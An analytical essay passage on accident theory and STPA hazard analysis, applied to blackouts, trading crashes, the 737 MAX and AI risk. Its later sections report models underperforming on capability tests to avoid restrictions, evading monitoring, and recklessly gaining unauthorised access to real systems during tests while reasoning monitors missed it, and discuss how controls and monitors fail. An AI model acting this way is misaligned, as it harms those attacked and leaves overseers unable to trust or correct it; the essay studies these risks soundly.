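Perrow later conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. Many computers failed at the start of 2000 because their software could not handle the new date, but the failures stayed isolated.

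### Leveson's alternative

Leveson and her co-authors argue that both sides of this debate wrongly assume accidents begin with something failing. Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first state what must never happen, such as power being on while the door to a high-voltage source is open. They then work out who or what enforces each safety constraint.

The enforcer, or controller, can be a machine, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Each needs a process model, a representation of the current state of what it controls, and feedback to keep that model accurate. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that the relief valve was closed because their feedback showed the command sent to the valve instead of its actual position. The Mars lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still descending.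 A wrong process model explains both accidents, even though the valve was broken and no part of the lander was.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, applies this idea before an accident. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, and turn these into safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure, showing each controller, its actions and its feedback.
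3. For each action, ask whether it could be unsafe if it is missing, if it happens when it shouldn't, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through a wrong process model or missing feedback.

### An STPA example

The owner of a backup relay on a power line wants to avoid both a blackout and the damage or injury from a short circuit that stays connected. The relay measures voltage and current at one end of the line, and its only action is to trip the line.

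| How the trip could be unsafe | Example | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A breaker on the next line jams during a fault and the relay does nothing | Trip if a fault on the next line persists |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A heavy load at low voltage looks like a fault | Don't trip a healthy line during a brief overload |
| It comes too early | The relay trips before nearer equipment has had time to act | Wait for the nearer equipment |
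| It stops too soon | The signal ends before the breaker has opened | Hold the signal until the breaker opens |

The fourth step traces the second unsafe trip to the relay's process model, which treats any low ratio of voltage to current as a fault. The first two constraints also conflict, because one requires a longer reach and the other a shorter one. The engineer might shorten the reach and protect the next line with another device. The analysis also raises the question of who will relieve the overload if the relay leaves the line connected. In Ohio in 2003, no automatic equipment was set up to do this.

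A traditional failure mode analysis lists the ways a part can break and traces the effects. For this relay, the list would include failing to trip and tripping because of an internal defect. It could easily omit tripping on heavy load, because the relay would be following its settings. STPA requires the analyst to consider that case, although an experienced engineer might think of it anyway. Engineers already knew about this danger before the 2003 blackout, so a better way to find it would not have been enough unless someone acted on the result.

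The argument that STPA finds more hazards is stronger than the evidence that it does so in practice. Leveson and her co-authors list uses of her wider approach in the space shuttle programme, missile defence and a Boston hospital. In a model of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo more work. This result surprised the managers, but the study did not compare the approach with another method. A fair test would have separate teams analyse the same design using different methods, then count the real hazards each team found.

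Leveson's theory is also hard to refute, because after any accident someone can name a constraint that nobody enforced. This is a smaller problem for her than for Perrow, because engineers can use her theory as a design method and judge it by the hazards it finds, whereas Perrow used his to argue for closing an industry.

### Which of the cases were normal accidents

Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires several failures that interact in an unexpected way. Some of the cases, such as the American fund halts of 2015 and the Chinese trading halts of 2016, had no known component failure. Perrow did include faulty designs and procedures among the things that can fail, so a bad rule could count as a failure, but the term would then cover almost anything that contributes to an accident. Leveson's account fits these cases more naturally, because under it an accident can result from rules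 that did not enforce the right constraint, even if nothing broke.

If bad rules count, the remaining questions are whether the interaction was unexpected and whether someone made a large, avoidable mistake.

| Case | Unexpected interaction? | Large avoidable mistake? | Normal accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Yes | In part | The closest match |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Yes | In part | Probably |
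| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Yes | None clear | Yes, but with little harm |
| US fund halts, 2015 | Yes | In part | Arguable |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Mainly in how it spread | Yes | Not in how it began |
| China, 2016 | In part | Yes | Probably not |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | In part | Yes | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | In part | Yes | No |

The Iberian blackout most resembles Three Mile Island. In the blackout, operators followed an agreed procedure for swings in power, which worsened another problem that their instruments did not clearly show. The 737 MAX is more like Challenger, because engineers had raised the relevant dangers and managers went ahead anyway.

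Min and Borch make the fullest case that the Flash Crash was a normal accident. Trading programs respond to the same orders within millionths of a second, which leaves people little time to step in. They also argue that safeguards made the crash worse, as Perrow would expect. Firms did make it worse by pausing their own trading, but the exchange's five-second halt probably helped. A safeguard that loosens the coupling can therefore reduce the danger even in a complex and tightly coupled system.

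### Accident theory and AI

Researchers have applied both sides of the debate to AI. In 2018, Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI-based automated systems, in what Min and Borch describe as a conceptual discussion. Dietterich (2018) drew instead on high-reliability research in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI must together work as a high-reliability organisation. The software should look for anomalies and near misses, combine several different models in case one is wrong, and pass each problem to the person best able to deal with it.

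Dietterich's second recommendation is to avoid using AI where the surrounding organisation can't be reliable. His example is face recognition by South Wales police. Over 15 deployments, the software correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm might handle these errors safely, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not. Dietterich therefore doubts that any organisation could safely use the same software in police body cameras.

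Third, he recommends that AI watch the human team for overconfidence or inattention and have the power to halt operations. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies here, because a system that can stop work can stop it at the wrong moment, and halting is safe only if the work has a safe state to return to. The high-reliability model is also limited because it comes from organisations with stable, well-understood technology, whereas AI is changing quickly.

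Kroll and colleagues apply the lessons of past disasters to present-day AI, and reject the idea of existential risk from AI as a distraction from those lessons. They cite Perrow, but their main argument is closer to Hopkins's. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind major disasters, but commercial pressure, haste or a culture that discouraged bad news kept them from acting. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

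One of their AI examples is an American health-care program that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It operated as designed, but cost was a poor measure of illness. The developers missed this problem even though they had worried about bias.

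Kroll and colleagues therefore object to treating a model's benchmark scores, which measure only one component, as proof that it is safe. They make a similar objection to relying on filters to check a model's output or on a human to catch its mistakes. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, the blame may fall on the nurse who missed the error, even if the nurse had too little information to catch it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

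They suggest giving some staff the job of challenging safety claims, but they acknowledge that this can become a ritual. In experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew that the dissent was not sincere. Before the Challenger launch, several engineers sincerely warned about the cold, but the launch went ahead because they had no power to stop it.

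## Whether these accidents are easier to prevent than harm from general AI

Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to study past disasters instead of worrying about machines that might one day escape human control. Other researchers think loss of control deserves more effort, because it could be far worse and may be much harder to prevent. It is the most extreme part of general AI risk, which is the risk of severe harm from AI systems that can plan and act across many domains. Accidents caused by relays and selling programs are more manageable in some respects, but the usual argument for this has weak points.

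### Tractability, scale and neglectedness

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out where money does the most good, often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much harm a problem does, neglectedness is how little effort people already put into it, and tractability is how far a given amount of extra effort would reduce it.

Suppose narrow-system accidents cost $10 billion a year and the world spends $1 billion a year preventing them. If spending 10 per cent more ($100 million) cuts the harm by 2 per cent ($200 million), each extra dollar saves $2. Suppose general AI risk has an expected cost of $100 billion a year and the world spends $100 million a year reducing it. If spending 10 per cent more ($10 million) cuts the expected harm by only 0.1 per cent ($100 million), each extra dollar saves $10. In this example, narrow-system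 accidents are 20 times as tractable, but an extra dollar spent on general AI risk prevents five times as much harm.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real expected harm from general AI. They show only that reducing the easier problem isn't always the better use of money.

The argument that narrow-system accidents are more tractable has four premises:

1. The harm is bounded, because the machine does only one kind of thing.
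2. Engineers can find the faulty rule and change it.
3. Regulators and investigators already exist.
4. Society can learn from one accident before the next.

### Whether the harm is bounded: the false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle.

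The system had a very narrow task, which was to detect the light of missile launches and raise an alarm. It may well have operated as designed, because the satellites detected real light and the software classified it as launches, though outsiders can't check this without the specification. Although the system could only raise an alarm, this didn't limit the harm it could have contributed to. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet relations with the United States were very tense.

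The alarm doesn't prove that war was close. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a five-missile attack. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say they know of no accidental war, and that accidents have often raised international tensions without leading to escalation. They also think automation can give leaders more time in a crisis. But they warn that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations, and that people may surrender their judgement to a machine. Petrov relied on his own judgement, a safeguard that was not part of the software.

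How much harm a machine can do therefore depends on what people connect it to, as well as on how many kinds of task it can perform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it can only drive. This is correct about loss of control, but the Soviet warning system posed no risk of that kind either. The first premise holds for most trading programs and relays, whose accidents have been costly but recoverable for society as a whole. It fails for a narrow system that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons.

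### Whether engineers can find and change the rule

The case for the second premise is stronger. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that building a narrow AI tool makes developers do much of the safety work, whether or not they call it that. They have to define a measurable task, inspect the training data and compare the results with known answers. The finished tool has a limited output, such as a risk score or a possible match, so it is fairly clear where the tool's output ends and a person's responsibility begins.

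Investigators of accidents involving fixed rules have usually identified the rule, and often the setting that was wrong. The Iberian blackout is a partial exception, because some plants had no fault recordings. But a precise rule can still be a bad one. Boeing specified MCAS's movements to a tenth of a degree, and the health-care program that Kroll and colleagues describe predicted costs when it should have predicted illness.

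Changing a rule can also create a new hazard. For example, the cutout switches that the FAA told 737 MAX pilots to use also disabled the electric trim that the Ethiopian Airlines crew needed. China's stock market circuit breaker, meant to calm the market, was suspended after four days. Engineers can usually find the new fault too, so these setbacks slow prevention but don't make it impossible.

A more common obstacle was that people knew about the danger but did too little, as with MCAS and the relays in the 2003 blackout. The engineering problems were solvable, but persuading an organisation to act was harder.

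### Whether regulators and investigators are enough

Airline safety is the best evidence for the third premise. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated in *Airline safety* that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

These figures cover every kind of accident. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must account for some of the improvement, so the figures don't measure how much came from correcting automatic systems. Still, aviation has institutions that many industries lack. Airliners carry flight recorders, many countries have separate agencies that investigate crashes, and regulators can ground an entire fleet.

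In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest another reason for transport's success. When a vehicle hurts someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Social harms are much harder to trace to a social media company's recommendation program, and researchers still disagree about those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that steamboat, mining and early aviation companies once competed by cutting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost.

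Virginia's data centres had not reached that stage by July 2026, because no rule yet required them to stay on the grid. The third premise is therefore true of aviation but much less true of an industry that has only recently become large enough to endanger others.

### Whether society learns before the next accident

The Virginia events grew from about 1,500 MW in July 2024 to a net loss of about 3,800 MW in July 2026 while the rules were pending. NERC had explained the first event within six months, so most of the delay came from turning that explanation into a binding requirement. However, a rule about counting voltage dips might not have prevented the 2026 event.

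The expected number of repeat accidents is the accident rate multiplied by the time a fix takes. American regulators took about six and a half years after the 2003 blackout to approve a binding standard for relay settings. Over that period, a flaw that causes one accident every 20 years would cause about a third of an accident on average, while a flaw that causes one a year would cause six or seven. The second MAX crash came less than five months after the first, before Boeing had changed the software.

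Learning also requires someone to notice the error and report it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields can't eliminate mistakes, so they stay safe by preserving ways to report, contest, learn from and recover from them. On this view, the fourth premise depends on people maintaining these practices. It holds for rare accidents in well-monitored industries and is weakest where a flaw recurs quickly or the industry is growing faster than its rules.

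### Why general AI may be harder to correct

A relay's owner can make it trip less often by shortening its reach. Because the relay has no aims, it will not try to open the line some other way. A general AI system might resist this kind of correction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

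One concern is that a system can acquire a goal that nobody wrote down. In an experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This behaviour resembles a specification gap, but the code contained no instruction to go there that programmers could correct.

A capable system with the wrong goal might also resist people who tried to change it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to seek resources, continued operation and freedom from interference, even if its designers never intended it to, because these are useful for almost any goal.

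Laboratory experiments have produced mild versions of this resistance. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that penalising a model for evading oversight can instead lead it to produce outputs that evade the monitoring, which makes the fault harder to see.

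General systems can also carry an error from one field into another. A selling program can only sell, but an AI agent with access to the internet, payment accounts and cloud computers could use them together in ways its developers had not considered. The report therefore treats a system's access and permissions as part of the risk. The Soviet false alarm supports the same conclusion.

The greatest difference would arise if general AI's first failure were one from which nobody could recover. Suppose a technology has 20 hidden flaws, each of which causes one accident before engineers remove it. If every accident is recoverable, society suffers 20 accidents and ends up with a safer technology. If each accident has a 1 per cent chance of being irrecoverable, the chance that at least one is irrecoverable is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Learning by trial and error can therefore be reckless in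 the second case, even if it is a good policy in the first.

Regulators may also have little time to prevent harm from general AI. Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Its supporters expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years and quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. They think a century of technological progress might then happen in a decade. If they are right, regulators who needed six years for relay settings would be much too slow.

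### How good the evidence for loss of control is

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible". The evidence was mixed for autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself) and slightly against situational awareness (its ability to recognise its own circumstances).

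"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. For the most dangerous properties, a realistic experiment might be too dangerous to run, so strong evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly. Testing whether an AI system would escape by giving it a real chance to do so would be unsafe, whereas an engineer can bench-test a relay without risking a blackout.

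Three of the six researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so their modest conclusion is more persuasive than an alarming one would have been. They acknowledge choosing studies partly for how influential the studies were, which probably favoured striking results. Their assessment covers systems available up to mid-2025, though, and provides little evidence about newer ones.

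Uuk and colleagues' finding on situational awareness appears to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reports that models now regularly identify test questions as tests. Uuk and colleagues doubt that existing studies can separate self-knowledge from memorised text, and more generous scoring could have reversed their verdict. The distinction matters less for safety testing, because if a model behaves better on anything that looks like a test, the results will mislead its developers either way.

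### Models that entered real systems during tests

Some evidence now comes from outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

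The incidents were partly ordinary accidents, and Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think that the real targets were part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

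Anthropic could rerun a model from a chosen point in an incident, much as an engineer bench-tests a relay. A relay given the same readings trips every time, but the model's behaviour varied between reruns. One model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but continued in most reruns. The model that worried Anthropic most continued even when the company made the signs that the target was real clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in that model's training and did not find one.

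The behaviour could be only partly corrected. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for dangerous behaviour. These would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

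The incidents are not evidence that the models were seeking power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The company was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

One reassuring finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, is now out of date. The report drew on evidence from before December 2025, and the runs in these incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

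### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use it. This, they argue, would make controlling it "much more tractable". People can avoid giving a system dangerous amounts of power instead of trying to guarantee that an arbitrarily powerful one has good goals. An organisation can limit a program's access to what its task requires, stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and make its actions reversible.

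They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled the question. They regard nuclear war as different because no amount of observation will remove most of the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual adoption to filter out dangerous systems. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This is a reasonable account of how careful organisations behave, but a system can perform well in every earlier setting and still fail under a new condition, as has happened with much simpler machines. Virginia's data centres had protected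 their computers successfully for years before their combined response endangered the grid. Boeing relied on a related system's good record in a military tanker to support MCAS.

The two men call a system misaligned when it works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people intended. By that definition, the Flash Crash selling program and MCAS were misaligned. Misalignment in this sense has already occurred, and only the catastrophic version in advanced AI remains in dispute.

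Critics reject other parts of the essay. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. That narrows the disagreement to whether such a break will come and whether people would have time to respond.

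Kroll and colleagues object to the existential framing for a different reason, which is that it wrongly treats AI as so new that safety has to start from scratch. In their view, risks arise from whole systems of people, incentives and machines. Their point about organisations applies to AI companies too, since a misconfigured test is the kind of error that safety science studies. But it does not establish how capable future systems will be, and a company with excellent reporting habits could still build something it was unable to correct.

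### Harm that accumulates

Both sides tend to treat narrow harms and existential risk as separate subjects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that they may be connected. In the usual "decisive" account, catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "the decisive moment of human history". In the "accumulative" account, smaller harms that people normally class as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

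A society might lose its margin for error roughly as a heavily loaded power grid does, where each lost line reduces the margin for the next. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes one way this could happen. If AI-generated material fills an institution's everyday work, staff may find it harder to trace an error, challenge it or say who is responsible. Even modest error rates could then do lasting damage, because the institution would no longer have the means to correct them.

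Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm but think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also think Kasirzadeh's account relies too much on deliberate attacks, such as cyberattacks, when ordinary commercial incentives are enough to cause serious damage.

The accumulative account is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows where the thresholds are or how one harm adds to another. A trading loss and a blackout do not necessarily combine to weaken a society, and the reforms that followed some accidents made markets and grids stronger. But if Kasirzadeh is right, preventing narrow accidents also reduces existential risk, and the two goals conflict less than the tractability argument suggests.

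### Whether the two problems compete

Money for preventing these accidents and money for reducing general AI risk come mostly from different sources, so cutting AI safety research would not automatically pay for accident prevention. Airlines, utilities, exchanges and their customers pay to prevent accidents in their own industries. Spain's wind and solar producers, for example, bore the estimated €120 million cost of running extra gas plants. AI companies, governments and philanthropists pay for most research on general AI risk. Total spending on narrow-system safety would be hard to calculate because much of it is ordinary maintenance, such as cutting trees near power lines.

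Efforts to prevent both kinds of harm might be limited more by attention than by money. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislators or regulators, who have limited staff and time.

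Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. They add that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, since loss of control may always look less well established than dangers with simpler causes. These recommendations are in tension, and a regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much weaker evidence it would accept.

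Narayanan and Kapoor see a sharper conflict over policy. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a dangerous system, but it would concentrate power and leave society less resilient. Making such AI widely available has the opposite advantages and dangers. They think compromise on research funding is healthy, and some spending serves several purposes. For instance, tests of whether AI can persuade people or copy itself help guard against both deliberate misuse and loss of control.

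### Which safety methods carry over

Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that solutions to present problems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, could also help with far more powerful AI. They warn that methods that work today but fail on more capable systems could create a false sense of security. The table shows which methods from the accident cases might still work on more capable systems and which might not.

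| Method | With a fixed rule | With a general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the system can reach | Limits the damage | Also limits the damage, if the barrier is really in place |
| Replay the accident | Gives the same result each time | Can give a different result each time |
| Test before use | Finds faults under the tested conditions | Can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests |
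| Halt automatically | Works if stopping is safe | Works if stopping is safe and the system can't get round the halt |
| Add a monitor | Fails if it shares the system's blind spot | Can also fail if the system's reasoning misleads it |
| Learn from incidents | Works if someone acts in time | Fails if nobody detects the harm or can recover from it |

Limiting access carries over best to general AI because it does not require understanding why a system misbehaves. Hazard analysis also transfers in principle, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one method, STPA, to loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that several layers of defence, gradual release and safety testing should reduce AI accidents significantly. It separates accidents from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. The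 same measures may be less dependable against misalignment, for reasons given in the entries for testing and monitoring.

Developers can also make general systems narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control, so limiting any one of the three can reduce the danger. For example, developers can remove knowledge of a hazardous subject from a model, or use a less capable model for simple questions.

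The difficulty is partly commercial. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that a narrow tool requires good labelled data, established methods and specialist engineers. A police force or hospital without these can instead buy access to an existing general model, but it then loses the precise specification that made the narrow tool easier to check.
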